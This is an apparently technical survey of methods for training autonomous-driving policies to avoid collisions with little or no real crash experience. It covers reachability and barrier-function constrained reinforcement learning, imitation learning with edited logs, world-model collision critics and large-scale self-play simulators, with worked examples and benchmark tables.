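Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average with the worst moment. They point out that a vehicle has to keep a safe distance at every instant, and that a good average over a journey is no help if it crashes at one of them. Their method starts from a function h, which is zero or less when a state respects the limit. For a minimum gap of 2 metres, h is 2 minus the gap. The safety value of a state is the largest h that the car will reach from there on under its current policy. It obeys the rule

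V(s) = max{h(s), V(s′)},

where s′ is the next state.

Suppose a policy brakes late, and the gap to the van shrinks from 12 metres to 8, 5, 3 and finally 1.5 metres, where the car stops. The values of h are −10, −6, −3, −1 and +0.5. The safety value at each step is the largest h from that step onward, which is +0.5 throughout, so the state at 12 metres already counts as unsafe under this policy. If the car brakes a little harder and stops at 2.3 metres, the safety value is −0.3 at every step. The agent can still learn from this second run how little room was left, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 would only show that the car stayed within the limit.

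The agent learns V from its own driving, much as it learns the ordinary value of a situation, and the constraint is that V must be zero or less in every state from which the car can still stay safe. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single multiplier can't enforce this constraint because it puts the same penalty on every state. Each state needs its own multiplier, and a continuous road has infinitely many states, so Yu and colleagues train a second network that outputs a multiplier for any state. They cap the multiplier because it would otherwise grow forever in states where a violation is already unavoidable.

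The designer has to supply h and a way to compute it from the agent's observations, but doesn't need to supply a model of the vehicle. Yu and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy that respects the limit. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, among other conditions, and they acknowledge that their practical version departs from these assumptions.

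In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to stay between heights of 0.5 and 1.5 metres while following a circle that extended beyond both limits. The new method learned to follow the circle without crossing either limit. An agent with a hand-set barrier function also stayed within the limits, but it only flew horizontally because its barrier treated almost any vertical movement as unsafe. The new method also performed best on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which agents with lidar-like sensors have to avoid obstacles on the way to a goal.

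The zero violations in these results apply only to the finished policy. Yu and colleagues write that their agent breaks the limit more often early in training because it explores the edge of the safe region instead of staying well inside it. Many of these violations were harmless. The quadrotor's lines only marked heights, and some of the hazards in Safety Gym are marked areas that the agent can cross without hitting anything.

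### An index that rises before contact

Ma and colleagues tackled the vanishing cost signal with a safety index, a formula that reacts to danger before the limit is broken:

φ = σ + Dⁿ − dⁿ + kv.

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, D is the smallest permitted distance, v is the closing speed, and the designer chooses σ, n and k. The index must not rise above zero, and if it is already above zero, every action must lower it.

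Suppose σ = 0.5 metres, D = 2 metres, n = 1 and k = 1.5 seconds. For a car closing on a van at 10 metres per second, the index is φ = 17.5 − d, which reaches zero when the car is 17.5 metres away. To keep the index from rising above zero, the car has to brake at v/k, or about 6.7 m/s². An agent that brakes too gently at this point breaks the rule while still about 17 metres from the van, so it can learn from the mistake without hitting the van.

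One network learns from recorded steps how far each action pushes the index past its permitted value, and another sets a penalty weight for each state. The agent needs no model to do this, but the designer still needs some knowledge of the car. At 15 metres per second, the index in the example would require braking at 10 m/s². If the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s², no action satisfies the rule, and the designer has to raise k to about 2. Ma and colleagues prove that the finished policy never breaks the limit, assuming that a permitted action always exists.

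On four Safety Gym tasks, their agent settled on policies without violations, while the other constrained methods kept violating the limit. It earned somewhat less reward, partly because agents that drove straight across the hazards reached their goals sooner. As with Yu and colleagues' method, only the finished policy was free of violations. The agent had a few at the start of training, and the researchers suggest that a safe starting policy might remove them.

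Ma and colleagues also trained the agent to cross a simulated copy of a real junction, giving it the exact positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles instead of lidar readings. At the end of training, the agent's cost rate was still about 0.5%, which the researchers traced to simulated vehicles that occasionally drove into its car after it had stopped. They then ran the policy on a computer made for automated vehicles, connected to the simulated traffic rather than to a real car. The policy still satisfied the constraint set by the index when the researchers added random errors to its observations, including errors with a standard deviation of up to 20 centimetres in the positions of other vehicles.

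### Zero violations during training

Only one of these methods, CRABS, aims for zero safety violations from the first step of training. Luo and Ma (2021) observe in *Learning Barrier Certificates* that an agent that learns safety by comparing safe and unsafe runs needs some unsafe runs, so it can't avoid violations during training. CRABS starts with a policy that is safe but achieves almost nothing, and a description of which states are unsafe. It is given no model of how the system moves and no earlier data.

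CRABS learns a barrier certificate, h, which resembles a control barrier function but certifies the safety of a single policy. The value of h must be at least zero in the starting state and below zero in every unsafe state. Whenever h is at least zero, the policy's next action must keep it at least zero. If h meets all three conditions, the policy can never reach an unsafe state.

The algorithm has to predict the next state to check the third requirement, so it trains a group of networks on the data collected so far and requires all their predictions to stay inside the certified region. It then searches the region for counterexamples (states from which at least one network predicts an exit) and corrects the certificate until it finds none. After that, it improves the policy's reward while keeping the policy inside the region.

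To collect new data, the agent tries random variations on its current policy. It carries out a variation only if all the networks predict that it will stay in the certified region, and otherwise uses the certified policy. With the new data, the networks agree over a wider area, so the certified region grows, and the process repeats.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks with a pole that swings from a pivot or balances on a cart. In three of the tasks, the agent earned the most reward close to the edge of the unsafe region. CRABS had no violations in any of its four training runs per task. The four other algorithms typically had hundreds, and needed at least 80 unsafe runs even on a simple pendulum. Two of them had also received 40,000 steps of earlier data, which included unsafe runs not counted in their totals. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a hand-designed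 one, the agent broke the limit many times and earned little reward, so learning the certificate was important.

Each violation ended the episode and carried a penalty of −30. CRABS learned to avoid violations without ever committing one, which makes it the closest of these methods to learning without collision experience. In these tasks, however, a violation meant that a pole leaned too far or a cart went too near the end of its track.

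Balancing a pole is much simpler than driving a car. The state of each task consisted of two to four numbers, while one lidar scan can contain hundreds, and Luo and Ma found that accurate predictions become harder to learn as the number grows. They offer no formal guarantee, because the true next state may lie outside the networks' predictions. Traffic also makes it harder to find a safe starting policy, since even a stationary car may be hit, as the junction experiment showed.

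### Predicting the steps to a violation

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) ran the largest driving test of constrained learning covered here, using recorded traffic. They gave the agent a forecast of its own violations. After each simulated drive, software labels every step with the number of steps until the next violation, up to 60. A network learns to predict this number as a set of probabilities. The policy receives the prediction along with its usual observations, so it can take a predicted violation into account before it acts.

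The researchers added the forecast to five constrained learning methods and trained them in a simulator that replayed scenes from two public collections, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. Each agent received 120 lidar-like distance readings with a range of 50 metres. A collision or leaving the road incurred a cost of 2. The table shows the average cost per scene and the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination, first without and then with the forecast, for 1,000 test scenes from each collection.

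| Learning method | Cost, Waymo | Success, Waymo | Cost, nuPlan | Success, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

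The forecast lowered the cost for four of the five methods on Waymo scenes and three on nuPlan scenes. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. TRPO-PID's cost on nuPlan scenes more than doubled. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of the differences are statistically significant, but their tests compare scenes, not separate training runs, so retraining might produce a different pattern.

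The forecast helped more clearly when the researchers added random errors to the distances. Even fairly low noise raised the cost of CPO from about 2 to over 10, while the cost of CPO with the forecast stayed below 3.

An average cost can also hide severe events. With the forecast, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 1.54 on Waymo scenes, with a standard deviation of 7.13. Since no cost is negative, a small number of scenes with many violations must account for much of the total. The agents were still far less safe than the recorded human drives, which had an average cost of 0.16 when the simulator replayed them.

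This learning depended entirely on simulated crashes and departures from the road, because only those events produced labels. The same procedure could count the steps until the gap becomes too short, but Keswani and Bhattacharyya did not try this.

### Judging an action without a model

A conventional barrier function rates states, so a filter that uses one has to predict which state an action will lead to. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, removed this step by rating each combination of state and action directly. Their function, Q, is zero or less if the action is safe in that state. It follows the same worst-moment rule as Yu and colleagues' safety value, except that it assumes the safest available action from the next step onwards:

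Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min Q(s′, a′)}.

The minimum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Once a network has learned Q, the filter can look up the Q value of any proposed action without a model of the car.

The network can learn from recorded steps through reinforcement learning, which needs no prior controller but gives no guarantee. It can also learn from the runs of a controller that is already safe from some starting points, such as an emergency braking system. This second method allows a guarantee if the designer keeps a margin for the network's errors. If the largest error is ε, the limit must be tighter by 2ε / (1 − β), where β is a constant between 0 and 1. In the experiment, ε was 0.083 and β was 0.1, so the required margin was about 0.18, and the researchers used 0.2. They checked the error only on samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

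He and colleagues tested the version based on reinforcement learning on a small simulated vehicle among four round obstacles. They compared it with a filter that first learned a model of the vehicle and then a barrier function from that model. The table shows the share of 141 runs that stayed within all the limits. The potential-field controller uses a formula to steer the vehicle toward its goal, and its cautious version also steers the vehicle away from obstacles. The cautious version of the learned policy was penalized for violations during training.

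| Controller | No filter | Filter with a learned model | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field | 58.16% | 79.43% | 100% |
| Potential field, cautious | 81.56% | 80.85% | 100% |
| Learned policy | 70.92% | 79.43% | 96.45% |
| Learned policy, cautious | 82.27% | 89.36% | 100% |

He and colleagues think the filter with a learned model did worse because the errors in its model and its barrier add up. The state-action filter still failed in five runs with the learned policy, even though every run began in a state that both filters had rated safe. A conventional controller with an exact model of the vehicle stayed within the limits in every run when it planned at least 20 steps ahead. However, it took at least 33 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 to 3 for the new filter.

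The filter protects the vehicle only after training. To train it, the researchers randomly sampled a million combinations of state and action from a region that extended beyond the permitted one. They state that violations are inevitable while collecting such samples and suggest using a simulator.

### Violations without contact

Those violations don't have to be crashes if the designer sets the limit short of a collision. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) sets it at the edge of a learned safe set for a car that has to avoid an obstacle on a slippery road. The cost is zero inside the set and rises gradually to 1 as the car moves further outside. The agent therefore incurs a cost when a collision is becoming hard to avoid, and the size of the cost distinguishes slight violations from severe ones.

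By contrast, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) assigns a cost of 10 to a collision in its driving tests and no cost to a near miss. Leaving the road also has a cost of 10, because with a lower cost the agent may drive off the road instead of learning to avoid other vehicles. According to the paper, a cost based on a risk field, which assigns a danger level to the space around the car, can speed up early learning.

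A limit set well short of contact gives the agent violations to learn from, but it does not stop the car. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and needs 6.25 metres to brake to a stop. The designer sets the limit at 12 metres from the obstacle, and a separate system brakes fully at 8 metres. If that system takes a tenth of a second to react, the car stops 0.75 metres short of the obstacle. An agent that fails to slow down breaks the limit for four steps before the system takes over, and a Lagrangian or reachability method can learn from each of those steps. Without the separate system, the car would hit the obstacle 0.8 seconds after the fourth step.

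## What can be learned from driving records without crashes?

Most of the methods so far let an agent act and then limit the harm, but a policy can also learn from recorded human driving. In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce what a human driver did in each recorded situation. The recordings, known as logs, contain almost no collisions, because crashes are rare and drivers of data-collection vehicles usually brake or steer away in time. The network therefore learns without collision experience, but it also sees very few mistakes, and so very few examples of how to recover from one.

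A small mistake can then grow. If the network steers slightly wide of a parked van, the next view differs a little from anything in the logs, its next action is less reliable, and the car drifts further. Li, Wolinski and Lin (2019), in *ADAPS*, give a limit for the worst case. Suppose the network differs from the human driver on a fraction ε of steps in situations like those in the logs, and one step can cost at most C. Over T steps,

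extra cost ≤ C × T² × ε.

For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit is 10C. It would be 0.1C if each mistake affected only its own step. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the limit instead of doubling it, because an early mistake can spoil every later step.

### Adding simulated accidents

ADAPS uses a simulator to generate the accidents that crash-free driving records lack. A policy first drives a simulated car with a front camera until the car hits something. A second program then replays the approach to find when the danger first became detectable and when the car could last have avoided the collision. It calculates safe paths around the obstacle from the car's positions between those two moments. The simulator places the car at many points on these paths and records the camera image and the correct steering angle at each.

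The policy consists of three networks. One detects whether the road ahead is dangerous, one follows the lane, and one steers around obstacles. Li and colleagues compared this policy with a single steering network using an NVIDIA design. Both policies completed every run on empty roads. The table shows how often each policy avoided a stationary obstacle and returned to the lane, with 50 obstacle positions tested per road.

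| Training data | Policy | Straight road | Curved road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following only | Three networks | 0% | 0% |
| Lane following only | Single network | 0% | 0% |
| Plus one accident on the straight road | Three networks | 100% | 0% |
| Plus one accident on the straight road | Single network | 0% | 0% |
| Plus one accident on each road | Three networks | 100% | 100% |
| Plus one accident on each road | Single network | 0% | 0% |

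The policies trained without accident data drove into the obstacle. One accident was enough to correct this for the three-network policy, partly because the software derived 74 safe paths and about 67,000 labelled images from the straight-road accident alone. However, what the policy learned on the straight road did not carry over to the curved one, so the perfect scores apply only to roads and obstacles very similar to those in training. Accident data alone are also not sufficient, since the single network failed even with them. It had no part that could judge whether the road was dangerous, so it used the data only to learn steering angles.

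The network that steers around obstacles learned from safe paths, not from the impact. The software used the location of the crash to determine where to calculate those paths. For a known obstacle on a known road, a designer could probably calculate similar paths without a crash.

### Editing safe drives

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, created the mistakes and the recoveries by editing the logs. Their network learned from about 60 days of continuous driving by Waymo's human drivers. It takes as input drawings of the scene from above, rather than camera images. The drawings cover an area of 80 by 80 metres and show the road, the route, the traffic lights, and a box for each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The network outputs the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a map of the probability that the car will cover each point.

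When this network only copied the drivers, it would get stuck behind a vehicle parked in a narrow street or hit it. Its input included the car's recent positions, so it could also learn to stop at a stop sign only when those positions showed the car already slowing down. When the network drove by itself, no human driver began to brake, so the car didn't stop. To prevent this, the researchers removed the past positions from half of the training examples.

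To create a mistake, the software takes a recorded path and keeps its start and end. It moves the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turns the car by up to 60°, and fits a smooth curve through the new point. At the midpoint the car is off its recorded path, and the rest of the curve brings it back. The software can easily redraw a drawn scene from the new position, but doing the same with camera images would be much harder.

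The software discards curves that are too sharp to drive, but keeps those that run into other road users or off the road. It can then calculate a collision loss from the overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects:

loss = (1 / N) × Σ B(x, y) × O(x, y).

N is the number of cells in the drawing. B(x, y) is the predicted probability that the car will cover cell (x, y), and O(x, y) is 1 if another road user occupies that cell and 0 if not. Suppose the drawing has 12 cells, and a parked van fills two of them. The table gives B for each cell.

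| | Far left | Centre left | Centre right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest ahead | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 (van) | 0 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 (van) | 0 |
| Nearest | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is (0.5 + 0.4) / 12 = 0.075. If the network moves its whole prediction one cell to the left, the probabilities in the van's cells become zero, and so does the loss. Lowering the probability in any other cell does not change this loss. Similar losses penalise leaving the road and straying from the shape of the intended path, so the losses together indicate where the car should go instead.

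The software produces this signal by multiplying two drawings and adding up the result, so no vehicle has to drive into anything. But training still includes collision experience under the strict definition, because some of the edited paths pass through other vehicles. A designer could avoid this by discarding those paths and drawing every object a metre larger than it is, so that each overlap would be a virtual collision.

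The collision loss depends on the edited paths. In an unedited log, the human driver's path never overlaps another vehicle, so the loss is useful only early in training, while the network's predictions are still poor. Once the network copies the driver well, the overlap is close to zero and the network learns nothing more from it. Edited paths keep producing overlaps throughout training.

Edited examples create a conflict, since the network is trained to avoid collisions but also to copy a path that may run into a van. Bansal and colleagues give these examples a tenth of the normal weight. They also use imitation dropout, which switches off the copying losses for a random half of the examples, so the network learns from that half only through the other losses, such as those for collisions and road edges.

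The researchers added these parts one at a time and tested each version in 20 simulated situations of each kind.

| Version | Collisions with a parked car | Recoveries from a position off the lane centre |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | About half | None |
| With edited paths | About half | About half |
| With collision and other losses | About half | About half |
| With half the weight on copying | About half | All |
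| With imitation dropout instead | 10% | All |

Edited paths clearly taught the network to recover. The evidence for the collision loss is less direct, because adding it did not noticeably reduce collisions with the parked car until the network also imitated the recorded driving less. Its benefit therefore depends on how strongly the other losses favor following the recorded path. The 10% collision rate is two collisions in 20 tests, and some of those tests began at speeds that may have made a collision unavoidable.

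When approaching a slow car at high speed, the full version did worse than the version with half the weight on copying. In two of the tests, the full version tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road. The version that only copied predicted where human drivers would go in unedited logs more accurately than the full version, even though it drove much worse. Accuracy on safe logs is therefore a poor measure of how well a policy avoids obstacles.

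Bansal and colleagues also ran the full version on a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns. They published videos of these drives but no collision rates, and wrote that the network was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### Inferring a boundary from what drivers avoid

ChauffeurNet requires information about which objects the car must not touch, but some dangers are harder to define. Tailgating, for example, is unsafe even though the cars don't touch. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) infer the unsafe states from the difference between what a careful driver does and what a careless one would do.

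Inverse constraint learning works out a hidden rule from the behaviour of someone who obeys it. One such method needs recorded safe runs, a model of how the vehicle moves, and a simple controller that heads for the goal without regard to safety. If the controller would drive straight through the space where a van is parked, but every recorded driver goes around it, the method treats that space as unsafe because safety is a plausible reason for the detour.

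A network assigns each state x a score c(x). Training pushes the score towards +1 for states that the simulated controller visits and towards −1 for states in the recorded runs:

loss = Σ (1 − c(x))² over simulated states + Σ (1 + c(x))² over recorded states.

If a fraction p of the visits to a state come from the simulated controller, the loss is smallest when the state's score c is 2p − 1. A state scores +1 if all of its visits come from the controller and 0 if half of them do. With a threshold of 0.6, which the researchers used in two of their four tasks, a state counts as unsafe if at least 80% of its visits come from the controller.

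The method then trains a barrier function on these labels, uses it to filter the controller, and simulates the controller again. The filtered controller avoids the places already marked as unsafe. Where it still goes somewhere the recorded drivers do not, the network updates its scores, and the cycle repeats. (To save time, most of the experiments used a simple search over possible actions in the early rounds and trained the barrier function only in the last.)

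In-distribution barrier functions, which Castañeda and colleagues proposed in 2023, do not need the careless controller. As Yang and Sibai describe the method, a network first learns how likely a recorded driver is to take each action in each state. The software then simulates actions that the driver would be unlikely to take and labels the resulting states as unsafe. Another method, ROCBF, labels states at the edge of the recorded region as unsafe.

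Yang and Sibai compared their method with a barrier function trained on the same simulated runs with correct safety labels. In the table, "reached goal" means the share of runs that ended successfully.

| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Reached goal, inferred labels | Collisions, correct labels | Reached goal, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot around a circle | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
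| Car at constant speed around a square | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor above the ground | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The inferred labels were almost as good as the correct ones for the car, but much worse for the quadrotor, which has six state variables compared with the car's three. Training the barrier function in every round reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%. The alternatives led to more crashes, in 65.7% of runs with an in-distribution barrier function and 75% with ROCBF.

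All of these methods assume, in some form, that unfamiliar means unsafe. This assumption has drawbacks even when it prevents collisions. With ROCBF, the simple robot never hit the obstacle, but it reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs. Yang and Sibai's method also marked open space far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the recorded runs were concentrated near the obstacle. On a road, a filter trained on ordinary driving might keep a car off the hard shoulder, even when using it is the only way to avoid a lorry that has stopped suddenly.

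The opposite error, treating unsafe behavior as safe, is more dangerous. If the recorded drivers often followed too closely without crashing, the method would tend to learn that their following distance is safe because it is common in the data. Dense recordings can also produce conflicting labels. In the tests of in-distribution barrier functions, unlikely actions often led to states close to ones the drivers had visited safely, so the same area received both safe and unsafe labels.

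Yang and Sibai's method uses only safe recordings, but the careless controller enters the forbidden region in simulation. The software receives no signal that this is a collision and does not need to simulate an impact. Like most safety filters, it needs a reliable model of the vehicle's motion.

### Crashing in an imagined future

Another way to test actions that no recorded driver took is to predict their possible outcomes with a world model trained on driving logs. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses such predictions to train both a policy and a collision critic, a network that predicts whether a proposed movement will lead to a collision.

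The world model represents road users by their positions and headings. It divides movement into half-second pieces and chooses each road user's next piece from a list of 1,024. The policy first learns to copy recorded drivers. It then trains in the world model, where other road users respond to what it does. The reward is between 0 and 1 for progress on a drive without a collision, and −1 for a collision, which happens only in imagined traffic.

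The critic learns from these imagined drives which situations are followed by a collision within the next five pieces, or 2.5 seconds. While the car drives, the policy proposes a movement and the critic checks it. If the critic predicts a collision, the policy adds the rejected movement to a list and proposes another, taking the whole list into account. It can do this up to five times per step.

In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recorded traffic, the planner had a collision rate of 1.68% when other vehicles reacted to it, compared with 2.36% for the best competing planner. When the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, the rates were 2.43% and 3.02%. Most of the benefit came from correcting movements while driving. With the corrections switched off, the same trained policy had a collision rate of 2.20% in the researchers' comparison of training methods, only slightly below the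 2.34% of a policy trained only to copy drivers. Rejecting unsafe movements and drawing new ones at random, without the list, gave a rate of 2.09%.

The critic's threshold determines how many collisions it misses and how often it interrupts safe driving. Guo and colleagues measured both.

| Threshold | Share of collisions detected | Share of warnings that were correct | Average warning time | Collision rate | Progress |
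|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 93% | 21% | 3.7 s | 1.47% | 77.5% |
| 0.75 | 74% | 68% | 2.1 s | 1.68% | 94.2% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 87% | 1.0 s | 2.00% | 94.7% |

At the chosen setting of 0.75, the critic still misses about one collision in four, so it provides a useful warning but doesn't guarantee safety. At 0.70, the car collides less often but makes nearly a fifth less progress.

*DreamerAD* (2026) trains a policy in a world model that predicts a compressed version of the scene. In its selected examples, after only copying drivers, the policy drove too fast and hit stationary vehicles. After training in the world model, it stopped behind those vehicles. This is encouraging, but selected examples do not show how often the policy still fails.

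### Why imagined crashes may not happen

A world model trained only on safe driving may predict a safe outcome for any action. Suppose a car in the logs approaches a stationary van a thousand times, and the driver brakes every time. A model that always predicts the car will stop is very accurate on these logs. If a planner then uses the model to simulate keeping the same speed, the model may still predict that the car stops, and braking would appear unnecessary.

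In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe an "optimistic bias" in world models, whose predictions can make a pedestrian in the car's path vanish or turn grass into asphalt when the car drives onto it. They trained an "impartial" world model on failures made by editing safe logs. To create each failure, the software chooses a target, such as a building, a point beyond the edge of the road, or another vehicle's predicted position, and bends the car's path smoothly towards it. It then recalculates which parts of the space around the car would be occupied, as seen from its new position.

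This extends the idea behind ChauffeurNet from the policy to the world model. Using the impartial model to judge and improve existing planners raised their driving score by 1.7 percentage points. In the edited scenes, other road users keep to their recorded paths, so the model learns that two objects can collide, but not how a real driver would react or what happens after an impact.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measures the bias with real accidents. For each of 100 dashcam recordings of crashes, the researchers gave each world model a single image and the path the car actually followed, then checked by eye whether the predicted video contained the collision. From half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted it in 9% and 12% of cases. A model trained on both ordinary driving and accident videos predicted it in 86%.

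Vista and GEM most often failed by predicting that the car would slow down or turn away from the path it had been given. Often the other vehicle moved at the same speed as the car, or the scene froze, so the gap between them never closed. A planner that uses positions, such as CorrectionPlanner, can at least move its own car exactly as proposed and check for overlaps. It could still underestimate the risk of a collision if its predicted road users get out of the way more reliably than real ones.

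Training on accident videos could also make a model predict collisions too often. On 50 safe clips from the same collection of dashcam recordings, the new model wrongly predicted a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for each of the others. On ordinary driving from another collection, no model exceeded 1%. The 8% rate represents only four clips, but it shows that the new model did not classify all dashcam footage as dangerous. The comparison does not separate the effect of the accident videos from the effect of a training loss that gives extra weight to other road users.

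The researchers also tested the new model on recordings from a real van that a person drove toward a pedestrian dummy on a cart. Each model later had to choose between continuing and braking at 30 moments before the dummy began to cross and 30 while it crossed. The new model chose correctly at 90% of the earlier moments and all of the later ones. Vista chose correctly at all of the earlier moments but only 30% of the later ones. The test was small, with six low-speed trials, and neither model controlled the van.

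The new model learned from 6,194 clips of other people's real crashes. A vehicle that used it would still have no collision experience of its own, and nobody would have to cause a crash to collect the data. This meets the strict definition of learning without collision experience, provided that the policy does not then train by crashing inside the world model.

A learned prediction is not always better than a simple one. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tested a world model in replayed recordings of traffic, where it detected 91% of collisions. A car that used the model's predictions collided in 2.8% of episodes, compared with 1.8% for a car that assumed every other vehicle would keep its current velocity. In 10 episodes only the world-model car crashed, and in 5 only the constant-velocity car did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The constant-velocity assumption isn't learned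 from data, so training can't bias it toward predicting safe endings, but it gave false alarms for 15.5% of safe actions, compared with 9.8% for the world model.

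## Is it enough to confine the crashes to a simulator?

A simulated crash injures nobody, so a team could let its agent have as many as it needs. The agent can learn from the impacts themselves, which saves the designer from having to devise a distance formula that captures danger. The team also doesn't need a safety filter that blocks manoeuvres that only look dangerous. The agent can practise, thousands of times a day, situations that are rare in driving records, such as a lorry braking hard on a bend. Such training supports only the weakest of the three claims, that no physical crashes occurred, but its supporters can reply that only physical crashes hurt people.

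### Gigaflow and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

The best evidence for this view comes from self-play, in which an agent trains among copies of itself, so the traffic around it improves as it does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained this way in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any recorded human driving. Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once on a computer with eight graphics processors, and each world holds up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The researchers put the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, which comes to under $8,000 for the whole run.

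Each agent starts at a random place on one of eight maps and has to reach a goal elsewhere on it. One neural network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, but each agent receives numbers that describe itself, including its size, its response to throttle and steering, and the weights in its reward. An agent can observe its neighbours' positions and speeds but not their goals or reward weights, so it can't tell in advance whether an approaching driver is careful or reckless.

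The reward has terms for reaching goals, keeping to the lane, driving smoothly and obeying traffic lights. An agent that hits a vehicle or pedestrian receives a penalty, and a larger one if it was going fast. An agent that can no longer avoid a parked van therefore still gains by braking. The weight on collisions differs between agents, so some drive aggressively and others cautiously. Gigaflow detects collisions by checking whether the paths of two moving boxes touch. It does not calculate the impact, so the agents learn nothing about how to control a car after another vehicle has struck it.

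The agents crash often at first. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, or about 80 seconds of computing, the agents left their lanes and crashed. After 100 billion steps, or about a day, all of them got through reliably. The agents needed a trillion steps to master merging three streams of traffic without traffic lights.

Most of these steps are routine driving, from which the agent learns little. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore calculate each action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it turned out than the agent expected. They discard steps whose advantage is less than 1% of a running estimate of the largest advantage. This removes about 80% of the data and makes training 2.3 times as fast.

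Agents trained only among competent drivers could come to rely on that competence. To prevent this, up to 5% of the agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason.

The researchers tested the finished policy in three other simulators without further training. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes (0.4%), and in nuPlan, which also uses recorded traffic, it had 15 in 1,118 (1.3%). They reviewed each collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five, all in Waymax. In most of the others, the car overlapped another road user when the scene began, or a simulated vehicle swerved into it. The researchers were judging their own policy, though they published videos of the collisions.

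They also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. This is over three times the 829,000 kilometres they give for American drivers between police-reported crashes. The comparison is misleading, because in this test the same policy controlled all the traffic, with settings that made every agent put safety first. The result shows that copies of the policy can drive safely among one another for a very long time. The Waymax and nuPlan results are better evidence of how it handles other kinds of driver.

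### What the 2026 benchmark scores measure

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the automated-vehicle software company Applied Intuition, applies self-play to maps of real cities. It takes only the road layout from recorded data and adds its own traffic, including parked vehicles, roadworks, jaywalking pedestrians and the wreckage of earlier crashes. Its reward is based on Gigaflow's.

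The table compares the two systems on three benchmarks. Val14 scores ordinary city driving in nuPlan for collisions, time to collision, progress, comfort and respect for traffic rules. InterPlan uses the same scoring but adds rare events, such as roadworks and accident sites. The realism score measures how closely simulated road users match the statistics of recorded traffic. TerraZero's realism score comes from a separately trained policy.

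| Driver | Val14 (0–100) | InterPlan (0–100) | Realism (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | 94.19 | 70.87 | 0.632 |
| Gigaflow | 93.8 | Not reported | 0.619 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 92.13 | 42 | Not reported |
| Recorded human driving | 82.05 | Not reported | 0.722 |

The human score on val14 is low because the simulator replays a recorded driver, who cannot respond when the simulated traffic behaves differently from the real traffic. A policy that beats this score is therefore not necessarily a better driver than a person. The 0.4-point difference between TerraZero and Gigaflow is small enough that retraining either system might reverse it.

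The InterPlan result is more impressive, since the best earlier planner scored 63.66. Wu and colleagues credit their varied training scenes, which resemble the benchmark's rare events. The score is therefore good evidence that an agent can prepare for rare events its designers have thought of, but weaker evidence about events they haven't considered. On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, the policy's main weakness was progress along its route, for which it scored 67.1, compared with 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions.

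*DriveZero* (2026), from the car maker Xiaomi EV, divides the work between a teacher and a student. The teacher is a policy called DriveRL, which receives exact positions from the simulator and learns by reinforcement learning. At each step, its reward is

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆) / 110).

Here h is a penalty for a serious safety failure, d is 1 if such a failure ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores q₁ to q₆ rate safety, compliance with rules and comfort from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies these scores, so a car that scores 0 on one earns nothing for the other five. A flawless drive of 110 steps earns 1 point from this part of the reward.

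The student sees only camera images and learns to reproduce the paths the teacher drives. It can therefore learn from the teacher's collisions without having any of its own, but the system as a whole still depends on collision experience.

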